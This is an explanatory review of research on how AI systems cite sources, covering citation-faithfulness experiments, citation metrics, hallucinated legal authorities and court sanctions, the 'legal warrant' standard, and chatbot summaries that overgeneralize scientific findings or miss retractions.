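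The control mattered more for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. By a loose count, which included any citation of the altered passage, the model cited these passages 79% to 90% of the time. The planted words did not raise this rate, which was 100% without them because the researchers had chosen passages that the model cited.

Khan and Bhuyan point out a weakness in the whole approach. Once the cartoon summary contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the", a model that cites the summary could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They haven't checked by hand how often this explains the result. They also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, which makes sense because the rewards didn't depend on choosing the right citation.

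In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B decides to cite by changing its internal values, because experiments on a model's text can't show this directly. They asked the model the same question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation or to end the sentence without one.

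When the document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question was "What is the capital of Uganda?", swapping the model's internal values at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded identically in both runs. The model appears to mark the name as a repeat from the document, and this mark feeds into the later decision to cite. The values at the answer, "Kampala", had less influence than one would expect if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there.

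Van Dort and Heuss also changed the citations with almost no effect on the answers. When they amplified the relevant components by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly omitted. This suggests that the decision to cite is at least partly separate from the process that produces the answer. But they didn't map the components that produce the answer, so the two sets may overlap. The main experiments also used single facts and very short documents, and larger models may work differently.

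### The case for the standard

AIS has gaps, but two people with the source in front of them can usually agree on whether it supports the claim. Experts may well disagree about whether a blog is good enough for a medical answer, because that depends on the field, the alternatives and the reader's purpose. A support check also gives the reader a page on which to find the claim.

Checking whether a source supports a claim can also be automated cheaply. *DeepTRACE* required about 80,000 comparisons between statements and sources, which would have been too expensive to do by hand. Hirsch and colleagues' more complicated method, which had to identify the type of fault, matched human verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences (κ = 0.62), somewhat below the agreement between two people (κ = 0.71).

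A score that takes little work to compute lets developers try many changes and keep those that work. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) uses ALCE's measures to compare small open models. With examples in the prompt, Llama 2 7B had an F1 score of 38.8, where F1 combines recall and precision and is high only if both are high. Further training on the task raised the score to 56.0. Other researchers have trained models with rewards for good citations and evaluated them on the same measures, as in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024).

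Some of the progress also shows the limits of the score. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an add-on for a model with 8 billion parameters that inserts citations into finished text. It reports an F1 of 59.8 when the add-on supplied the citations for answers by a model almost nine times as large, against 59.7 when the larger model supplied its own. The two versions score practically the same on ALCE, even though citations added afterward by a second model can't show which passages the first model used.

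Developers can also raise a score more than they improve the answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. On the ambiguous factual questions, this raised recall by 8.6 percentage points when the program scored it, but by 4.6 points, about half as much, when human raters did.

Hirsch and colleagues tested two simple repairs suggested by their diagnosis. They told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without citations, and separately gave it excerpts from web pages in place of the researchers' notes. Each change raised recall by about 5 percentage points, but with only 50 questions and standard errors of three to four points on each figure, gains of that size could be partly luck. The excerpts also raised precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, which is stronger evidence of improvement.

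The clearest success so far has been on a simpler question, whether the cited page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by ten systems were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. Most of these had probably never existed. When three models used a short program to check their own links before finishing an answer, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same check but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

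## From 2023: legal answers and the rank of authorities

A legal answer can include a working link and an exact quotation and still misstate the law, because courts publish a good deal of text that isn't law. A judge's opinion may summarize the losing side's arguments or describe rules that later courts rejected, and the same document may include a dissent.

The rank of a ruling depends on the court that issued it. In the United States, a Supreme Court ruling on federal law binds every other court. A ruling by a federal court of appeals binds the trial courts in its region, or circuit. Elsewhere it is only persuasive, meaning judges may adopt its reasoning or ignore it. A ruling by a federal trial court, called a district court, binds the parties to the case but no other judge.

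A statement's authority also depends on which part of the opinion it comes from. The holding is the ruling that decides the case, and lower courts have to follow it. Dicta, a court's other remarks about the law, are not binding, and neither is a dissent. A holding can also be overruled by a higher court, or by the same court in a later case. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that records how later courts have treated each decision.

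### The right to be let alone

In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that federal agents had not conducted a search or seizure under the Fourth Amendment when they tapped a bootlegger's telephones without trespassing on his property. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in dissent that the Constitution's framers had given Americans "the right to be let alone", which he called "the most comprehensive of rights".

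Suppose an AI system answers a question about privacy by writing, "In *Olmstead v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that Americans have 'the right to be let alone'."

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Yes |
| Do the quoted words appear in it? | Yes |
| Did a Supreme Court justice write them? | Yes |
| Did the Court hold this? | No, it ruled for the government |

A rater who read the whole case would reject the word "held", but an automatic judge that saw only one passage might not. The official reports print the majority opinion and the dissents under a single citation, which begins at page 438. Brandeis's dissent starts on page 471, and the famous words are on page 478. A search tool that retrieves one paragraph from page 478 can easily miss the heading that identifies it as a dissent, much as it can miss the notice at the top of a preprint.

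The Court abandoned *Olmstead*'s rule on wiretaps in *Katz v. United States* (1967), but that didn't turn Brandeis's sentence into a holding. A majority later quoted the passage with approval in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), a case about obscene films in a private home. Neither case makes the answer correct. A careful answer could attribute the words to Brandeis's dissent and add that the Court later quoted them in *Stanley*.

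### Invented cases

Early concern about legal AI centered on cases that didn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a man suing an airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six fictitious decisions. When the other side and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about such filings, also lists seven misrepresentations of case law in *Mata*, so misdescription was already part of the problem.

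In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) put more than 800,000 questions about federal cases to four models that had no legal database to search. On questions that the researchers could check against records, the models' error rates ranged from 58% (ChatGPT 4) to 88% (Llama 2). Several questions concerned standing, such as which court had decided a case or when the Supreme Court had overruled it. The models did little better than chance when asked whether one Supreme Court decision agreed with another.

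Those models are obsolete, but progress since then has been uneven. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight successive versions of ChatGPT draft documents from the same 92 prompts. The share of citations that were invented or carried the wrong case name fell from around 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

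These percentages exclude real cases cited for things they don't say. Liu and colleagues found some evidence of that problem in the older models when they compared 300 of the holdings in Dahl and colleagues' data with the actual cases. They could confirm only 42, although the 300 may not be a representative sample.

### Tools that search real case law

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate American legal research. Both began selling AI tools that search their own databases before answering, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

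Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these products in the spring of 2024. They publicly registered their 202 questions beforehand so that they couldn't select ones the tools were known to fail. The set had 80 general research questions (including some from bar exam preparation), 70 that depended on the place or date, 30 that asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 that contained a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand.

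They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support a claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. Another grader, who hadn't seen the original grades, agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers (κ = 0.77).

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
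| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 |

GPT-4, which had no database to search, hallucinated more often than all three. Westlaw's high rate may partly reflect its longer answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis and 175 for Practical Law. One false statement was enough to fail an answer, so longer answers had more chances to fail. Magesh and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult questions, and the companies have changed their products since, so the figures don't measure the error rate for ordinary research in 2026.

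The advertisement was accurate in the narrow sense that Lexis's links led to real documents. But Magesh and colleagues describe three kinds of failure in how the tools used those documents.

Some answers reversed the holding of a case. Westlaw's tool answered that *Robers v. United States* established that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money, but the Supreme Court had held the opposite.

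Other answers presented a litigant's argument as a ruling. The defendant in *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* argued that a federal statute was unconstitutional, and the Tenth Circuit rejected the argument. Westlaw's tool described the case as recognizing that the statute was unconstitutional. *ChatGPT Unveils Its Limits* (2025) similarly reports that ChatGPT, when asked to extract principles of law from judgments, sometimes returned statements by the parties instead.

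The tools also got the hierarchy of courts wrong. According to one answer from Westlaw's tool, a Nebraska Supreme Court decision had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a US Supreme Court ruling on federal law. No state court has that power, and the Nebraska decision didn't mention *Millbrook*.

These mistakes can inflate or deflate a source's authority. Presenting the defendant's argument in *Winter Rose* as a ruling is plain authority inflation. The *Millbrook* answer inflates a state court's power and deflates a binding Supreme Court decision in the same sentence. Lexis's tool made a similar mistake when it described a question of employment law as unsettled in the Eleventh Circuit, setting two older district court rulings against the circuit's own recent, controlling decision. Magesh and colleagues didn't count inflation and deflation separately, so their results don't show the net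 shift.

They did estimate that the use of an inapplicable authority contributed to 38% of hallucinated answers from Lexis, 23% from Westlaw and 34% from Practical Law. Multiplying these shares by each tool's hallucination rate gives roughly 6 to 8% of all questions for each tool. The category only partly overlaps with authority inflation, because it includes cases about the wrong statute and excludes at least some of the arguments mistaken for rulings, which were classed as reasoning errors.

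The citators missed some errors. In a trial question before the main test, Lexis's tool answered with the overruled abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned and which had a positive symbol in the citator. The standard came from *Reynolds*'s description of *Casey*.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any source. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and omits any case the citator has red-flagged. If so, the reader sees the discredited rule presented as current law, without the citation that would have shown it was overruled. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes access to curated databases with citators as the real advantage of specialized legal tools. That advantage depends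 on whether the tool passes the citator's warnings on to the reader.

Complaints continued after the 2024 test. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study with public defenders, one participant described asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools questions such as whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity. The answers sounded reasonable, but the cited cases often didn't stand for the principles attributed to them.

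### Legal warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a standard that covers these errors, which they call legal warrant. They write it as a relation, W(c, a, k):

- c is a claim that could change what the user does, such as a deadline or a right.
- a is the authority offered for the claim, or a note that there is none.
- k is the legal context, including the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the case.

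The claim has warrant only if all five of these conditions hold:

1. The authority exists.
2. It supports the claim.
3. It applies in this context.
4. It is current on the relevant date.
5. It has the status that the answer gives it.

The context matters because the same claim and citation can be right for one user and wrong for another. The 30-day appeal deadline was wrong for the user who had lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs, because that user had 60 days. The same answer is warranted for someone who lost a federal civil case against a private company. A test based only on the claim and the citation would have to give both answers the same score.

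The invented *Olmstead* answer fails the fifth condition, since it gives a dissent the status of a holding. It arguably fails the second as well, because the case as a whole doesn't support "the Court held". The conditions overlap, and so do the eight failure modes that Taranukhin and Shwartz derive from them:

| Failure mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Existence | The case, statute or quotation doesn't exist |
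| Attribution | A real source doesn't support the claim |
| Authority status | The answer presents a dissent, dicta, a trial ruling or commentary as controlling law |
| Jurisdiction | The law comes from the wrong place or court system |
| Temporality | The rule is no longer in force, or not yet |
| Procedural posture | The answer ignores the stage of the case or who has to prove what |
| False-premise compliance | The answer accepts the user's legal mistake |
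| Epistemic overreach | The answer is confident although authority is missing or in conflict, or key facts are unknown |

A system could avoid most of these failures by refusing to answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore score the response separately. A refusal to discuss the veteran's deadline contains no false rule, but it leaves out the 60 days the user needs to know about. The best answer gives the ordinary rule, explains the exception and tells the user to confirm who the parties are.

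The standard also permits advocacy. A lawyer may rely on Brandeis's dissent to argue that the law should change if the brief identifies this as an argument, states the current law accurately and discloses contrary authority.

To try out the labels, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three answers to each of six questions by hand, without an AI system, and deliberately cited only real, on-topic sources. They split the 18 answers into 42 claim-authority pairs and labeled each one. The pilot shows that people can apply the labels and that an answer can pass a check for existence while failing on warrant. It doesn't measure how common such answers are. None of the 18 answers cites a dissent as a holding, although Taranukhin and Shwartz expect authority status to be one of the areas where existing tests miss the most.

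Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a full test of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time. Other legal systems would need their own scales of authority; civil-law countries, for example, give court decisions a different force. Experts will also disagree about unsettled law. Taranukhin and Shwartz would record the disagreement and penalize a system that presents a contested point as settled. They accept that their case would weaken if warrant scores rarely changed the overall judgment of a system.

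### Can models catch the error?

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, built a test that includes almost exactly the *Olmstead* error. It uses 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals. A model wrote short, accurate descriptions of each decision and then corrupted them in seven ways, which produced 3,396 claims in all. One kind of corruption, the authority swap, credits the majority's holding to a dissent or the reverse. Seven models then read the full decision and judged whether it supported each claim, refuted it or didn't address it.

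| How the claim was corrupted | Average accuracy of the seven models |
|---|---|
| A condition changed, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | 97% |
| The outcome reversed | 96% |
| A name swapped for another in the same decision | 91% |
| The majority and the dissent swapped | 86% |
| A plausible detail added | 81% |
| A remark added about an argument that never came up | 80% |
| A precedent added that the decision doesn't cite | 72% |

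Overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model could tell the majority from the dissent. Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall score, 97%, but got only 86% of the authority swaps right. Llama 3.3 70B had the worst overall score, 81%, but got 93% of the swaps right. Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b each got only 77% of the swaps right.

The 14% average error on swaps counts every answer other than "refuted", so a model that answered "not addressed" was marked wrong along with one that accepted the false standing. The figure also combines both directions of the swap. However, the models could read the entire decision, while a search tool working from single passages could not.

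Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from real briefs and gave models the harder task of finding them by searching a legal database. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the faulty citations, including 83.2% of those that misrepresented what a case says. But its F1 score was only 55.0%, which implies that around six in ten of the citations it flagged were sound.

A model may also choose a wrong holding when it should choose none. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, used a set of 5,314 excerpts from court opinions, each with the judge's description of a cited case's holding removed. The models had to choose the missing description from a list. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six ordinary language models picked a holding in 38 to 86% of these items.

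Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option and writes no text, did so in 30%, but it also chose "none" in 26% of the items that did contain the right holding. Most of the language models were small, inexpensive ones on low reasoning settings, so stronger systems may do better. Demir also halved the best language model's wrong citations by accepting its answer only when one of the probability models agreed.

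### What courts have found

Demir reports that by October 2026 a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it didn't support. The total fits Charlotin's database, which had 1,455 cases in May and 2,184 on 10 October, according to the legal data company Vaquill.

The 42% is a share of the cases that courts noticed, and the share among all AI-assisted filings could be higher or lower. A clerk can discover within minutes that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out that a brief misdescribes it. That would make misrepresentation look rarer than it is. But a fake case also prompts a court to examine the rest of the brief, which exposes misdescribed cases that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Lawyers misdescribed cases before chatbots,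 too, and the database has no earlier rate for comparison. Liu and colleagues' checker found several citation errors in briefs from before the era of language models.

Some court orders mainly concern real cases that were misrepresented. Charlotin lists three misrepresented cases and no invented ones for *Matter of Matos*, in which a New York court publicly censured a lawyer in November 2025. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a brief for the Chicago Housing Authority that misrepresented the law in fourteen places. A Cook County court ordered one attorney to pay $10,000 and the law firm to pay $49,500.

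More often, the two faults appear together. *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees, Double Costs* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) excerpts *Whiting v. City of Athens*, in which the Sixth Circuit found invented cases alongside real ones cited for propositions "they did not even discuss".

Specialized legal tools also appear in these records. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, which involved one invented case and two misrepresented ones, the lawyers told the court that they had used Lexis+ AI and pointed to its "hallucination-free" advertising. According to Vaquill, a lawyer in *United States v. Farris* (2026) admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel.

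No well-known order is mainly about a dissent cited as a holding. Such an order would be hard to find in the database, because its categories, as Pfefferkorn describes them, are fabricated cases, false quotations, misrepresentations and outdated cases, and this error would count as a misrepresentation. One of the closest documented AI errors comes from Magesh and colleagues' test. Westlaw's tool answered that the Ninth Circuit had held that a program using the interest on lawyers' pooled client accounts for charity automatically took the clients' property. A panel of that court had said so, but a larger group of the court's judges had reheard the case and overruled the panel.

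## From 2025: summaries that strengthen scientific findings

The limits of a result in a scientific paper often depend on small details of wording, such as the past tense or the number of participants. A summary that drops these details can turn the outcome of one trial into a general fact, even if every figure in it is correct. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often chatbots make this error. They call it overgeneralization, meaning that the summary's conclusion is broader than the original text's.

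### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee took 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals that cover many sciences, and collected 4,300 summaries of them from ten models. They added 600 summaries of 100 full-length clinical studies. In every text they looked for three kinds of broad claim, illustrated here with invented sentences:

| Broad claim | Restricted version | Generalized version |
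|---|---|---|
| Generic statement | "48 volunteers fell asleep sooner after the drink" | "People fall asleep sooner after the drink" |
| Present tense | "The drink worked no better than warm milk" | "The drink works no better than warm milk" |
| Advice to act | "Volunteers with insomnia slept longer" | "Doctors should recommend the drink for insomnia" |

A generic statement has no quantifier such as "48" or "most", so readers have to guess how many people it covers. "Children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children.

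A text with at least one of these claims counted as generalized. Two researchers coded the texts, and a third, who didn't know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them with close agreement (κ of 0.79 to 0.95).

One of the papers concluded that the diabetes drug dulaglutide "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control through 26 weeks" in young people with type 2 diabetes. It specified two weekly doses and the patients' other treatments, and added that the drug had no effect on body mass index. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option for improving glycaemic control" in this group. The summary leaves out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and adds a claim of safety that is not in the paper's conclusion.

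Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many summaries out of 100 had one under each of three prompts: a plain request, a request to work "step by step", and an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
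| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

The paper's best-known figure is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26 to 73% of cases. It comes from subtracting the 20 generalized abstracts from the number of generalized summaries. The low end is DeepSeek with the plain request (46 − 20) and the high end is Llama with the accuracy instruction (93 − 20), so much of the range reflects the prompt. These figures are also net, so DeepSeek's 26 is the 29 summaries that broadened a restricted abstract minus the three that narrowed a generalized one.

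The results also depend on the kind of journal. In the general science journals, 88 of the 100 abstracts already had a generalized conclusion, which left models little room to broaden them. Leading medical journals prefer the past tense, so the medical figures partly reflect models departing from that style.

Newer models tended to generalize more. With the plain request, the count rose from 34 for GPT-3.5 to 65 for ChatGPT-4o, though it fell to 41 for ChatGPT-4.5. Llama's count rose from 51 for version 2 to 89 for version 3.3. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts, but Claude's count also rose, from 19 for version 2 to 40 for version 3.7. The count of 40 is twice the abstracts' figure and almost the same as that of ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the models whose summaries did differ significantly.

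The instruction not to introduce inaccuracies backfired. Across all models, it raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, which makes them think of one, but they didn't test this explanation and tried only one wording of the instruction.

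For the 100 clinical studies, they also had summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, in which medical experts describe new research for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which confuses odds with probabilities. If half of the experts' summaries had such a conclusion, for example, then 83% of the models' summaries would have one, which is 1.7 times the experts' rate.

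The odds ratio of 4.85 also combines three very different models. Four of the six sets of summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest of the three, whose odds ratio against the experts was as low as 2. The ratio was 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The gap between the models and the human writers might be smaller if the writers had more reason to exaggerate, as university press officers do.

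### Models from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on models from 2026. The closest substitute is the work of Belem and colleagues, who measured changes in certainty. Certainty and breadth can change separately: "may help some patients" becomes more certain if "may" disappears and broader if "some" does. When larger models rewrote 397 scientific findings as news, they differed even in the direction of the shift:

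| Model | More certain than the source | Less certain | Net shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | +30.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | +7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | −15.9 |

GPT-5.4 deflated its sources twice as often as it inflated them, but the judge was a smaller version of the same model. Another method ranked the GPT models in the same order, though the judge could still be biased for or against a particular company's models.

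The judge also compared the findings with human-written news sentences about them, and found that 23.9% changed the level of certainty. The models' rates on this task ranged from 39.5% to 75.3%. The comparison is loose because journalists may have added context and had aims other than preserving the original meaning.

Belem and colleagues came closer to the 2025 test when they had five models summarize 500 abstracts as if for a literature review. The models raised the certainty of a claim 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Llama 3.3 70B raised the certainty of 12.3% of the claims. In the 2025 test, its summaries were broader than the abstract in 71 of 100 cases when it was given the plain request. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because a summary contains several claims and the 2025 coders counted the whole summary as broader if one claim was. Nobody has yet checked the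 judge's verdicts on whole documents against human ratings.

The studies reached different conclusions about remedies. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of 0, which makes a model's wording as predictable as possible, cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting increased distortion by 9 to 20%, mostly toward greater certainty. In their experiments, an instruction against unsupported content did no harm, and an instruction to preserve the source's certainty roughly balanced the increases and decreases in certainty. About 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty.

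Repeated paraphrasing can increase certainty further. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, nearly all of the change came in the first paraphrase.

The cause is unsettled. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* suggests that models may pick up the habit from experts, who often generalize too, or that the people who rate answers during training may prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. Belem and colleagues tested whether a model strengthens the claims that it supports when asked about them directly, and found practically no correlation.

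### Whether a broader summary is an error

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the 2025 test compares summaries with the most cautious part of a paper, the abstract. He argues that abstracts are written to be short and defensible, while readers expect a summary to explain what a result means, which requires some generalization. Researchers generalize far more in their own discussion sections. On this view, the test detects changes in wording but can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

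Some of the coded examples support Grawitch. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers in adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote that "the study concluded" that the surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers, and Peters and Chin-Yee counted this as an overgeneralization. They state that they didn't judge whether any broader claim was justified. Grawitch also tried their three prompts on their own article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the broad claims didn't reliably appear. He calls this check anecdotal because it involved only one article.

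An experiment on how people interpret generic statements partly answers this. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic statement ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, or with a hedge. Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions in 50 runs each.

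Generic statements scored about a third of a point higher for how widely they applied than past-tense or hedged versions. Laypeople rated the generic statements 0.32 points higher on this measure than psychologists did and 0.48 points higher than biomedical researchers did. Readers outside the field are therefore less likely to supply a limit that a summary drops. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave still higher ratings than laypeople, with gaps on credibility of 1.05 and 0.69 points, respectively.

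Participants also chose the best wording for a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the people who made a choice, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and 6% the bare generic statement, which is evidence against the idea that readers want the broader wording. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic statement in 26 of 50 runs, saying in one run that hedging "can dilute the message".

The reply has limits. Participants saw the conclusions without context, and some may have rated how broad a sentence sounded, regardless of what they believed about the finding. Laypeople took past-tense conclusions to apply much more widely than the specialists did, so forcing summaries into the past tense, as Peters and Chin-Yee propose, may not help much. The experiment also can't show which of the broader claims in the 2025 summaries were justified.

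That last question matters less than it seems when an answer cites a single paper. A model may have good grounds for a broad claim because other trials agree, and DeepSeek often gave this kind of reason for its ratings. But if the answer links to only one trial, it attributes to that trial a conclusion that depends on the others. The answer could state the trial's result first, then the generalization separately, with its own sources.

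### Answers written from abstracts

The model ratings that Thelwall published in May 2026 partly conflict with Grawitch's view of abstracts as the cautious part of a paper. In six of the eight journals, the abstract stated the main result more strongly than the discussion did. In the other two, which cover the humanities and social sciences, the sections were about equally strong. The conflict is only partial because Grawitch had the social sciences especially in mind and was writing about the wider implications that researchers draw, while the ratings cover only the main result.

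The difference matters when a paywall leaves an AI search system with only the abstract. If the discussion describes an effect as tentative and the abstract doesn't, the system can copy the abstract faithfully and still sound more certain than the researchers were. A reader who clicks the link will probably reach the same abstract, which seems to confirm the answer.

Thelwall didn't test such answers, though. The model, GPT-OSS 120B, had the full article and rated all three sections in one response, so its rating of the abstract may have depended on the rest of the article. The ratings cover 14,149 articles, all from the publisher MDPI. In seven of the eight journals, more than half of the sampled articles dropped out for missing a score, often because the article lacked one of the sections. Thelwall argues that human ratings are unnecessary because the question is how models read the text.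 That is reasonable, but one model's ratings can't show how other models read it.

Models can strengthen findings even when they have the full text. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, models summarized complete clinical articles, and the odds of a generalized conclusion were 6.7 times as high in the summaries as in the articles.

### Weighing several studies

A medical answer often has to combine studies of unequal quality. Experts do this in systematic reviews, collecting the studies on a question and judging how far to trust each one. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, built a test called MedEvidence from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an international non-profit. They gave 24 models the studies behind each conclusion and asked 284 questions about whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared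 with another. The models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or that the data were insufficient.

DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers most often, on 62.4% of the questions. GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. These models date from 2025 or earlier.

The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when the reviewers had called the effect uncertain. In those uncertain cases they tended to give a definite answer, treating weak studies as if they settled the question. Accuracy also fell as the reviewers' confidence in the evidence fell. A longer prompt with instructions to consider each study's design and grade its evidence didn't change the pattern. Extra medical training didn't help either, and most of the medically trained models did worse than the general models they came from.

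Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack skepticism toward poorly designed studies, but the evidence for this is less direct than it looks. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, taken alone, pointed to the reviewers' answer, and 41% of the time when none did. The classifications of what each study pointed to also came from DeepSeek V3. If it misread a question's studies individually, that question would land in the 41% group, and the model would probably misread the studies again when given them together.

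The models also had less information than the phrase "the same studies" suggests, because they received the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles and just the abstract for the rest. The researchers checked that the abstracts contained the necessary statistics, but an abstract may not mention the flaw that made a reviewer doubt the result.

### Retracted papers

The three offline models that Thelwall tested failed to recognize more than 80% of 161 retracted papers as retracted, even though journals had withdrawn the papers at least nine months before the models' training data ended. All three models were wrong about 125 of the papers and right about 14.

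Even correct answers often came with wrong explanations. For a paper on superconductivity, Google's Gemma 3 mentioned data fabrication, but according to the journal's notice, the paper misreported its materials, measurements and data processing.

The opposite mistake was rare. In about 49,000 usable answers on full-text papers in good standing, the models wrongly called a paper retracted 55 times, or 0.1%. "Not retracted" is the right answer for nearly every paper, so a model that has no information about a particular paper will usually be right if it gives that answer. For this reason, although the errors on the retracted papers all inflate a source's standing, they don't show that models are biased toward bad papers.

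AI training data often includes retracted papers without noting that they were retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, an October 2026 study, found no mention of the retraction for 79% of the papers it sampled. It estimates that peS2o, the training collection it examined, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, roughly a third of those it looked for. In health and biology the share was nearly half. An AI model did the reading behind these figures, and people checked very little of it. Human authors also miss retractions. In a separate sample of 397 retracted papers, 53% were still being cited a year or more after the retraction.

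Online checking could change this a great deal, because OpenAlex, a public index of research, flags 392 of those 397 papers as retracted. Models also tend to use such a label when they see it, as they did when a title began with "RETRACTED:". A test on corrections to European Union law gave a similar result. When five models saw the original and corrected passages without labels, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, close to chance. When each passage had a date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose the corrected one 99 to 100% of the time.

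The system still has to look up the paper's status. Thelwall notes that chatbots with web access can do this, but he didn't test whether they do. A search might also return an old copy of the paper without the notice.

### Preprints

None of these studies measures whether an answer describes a preprint as a preprint. Peters and Chin-Yee used only journal articles, and their coding would not catch a preprint described as a published study. "A published study found that 48 volunteers fell asleep sooner" has a number, the past tense and no advice, so it would be coded as restricted even if the source were a preprint. "A preprint reports that people fall asleep sooner after the drink" identifies the source correctly but would be coded as generalized.

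Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by giving a model the same manuscript twice, once with medRxiv's warning and once with a journal's name, and counting how often its answers describe each version's status correctly. A third copy with neither would show what status the model assigns by default.

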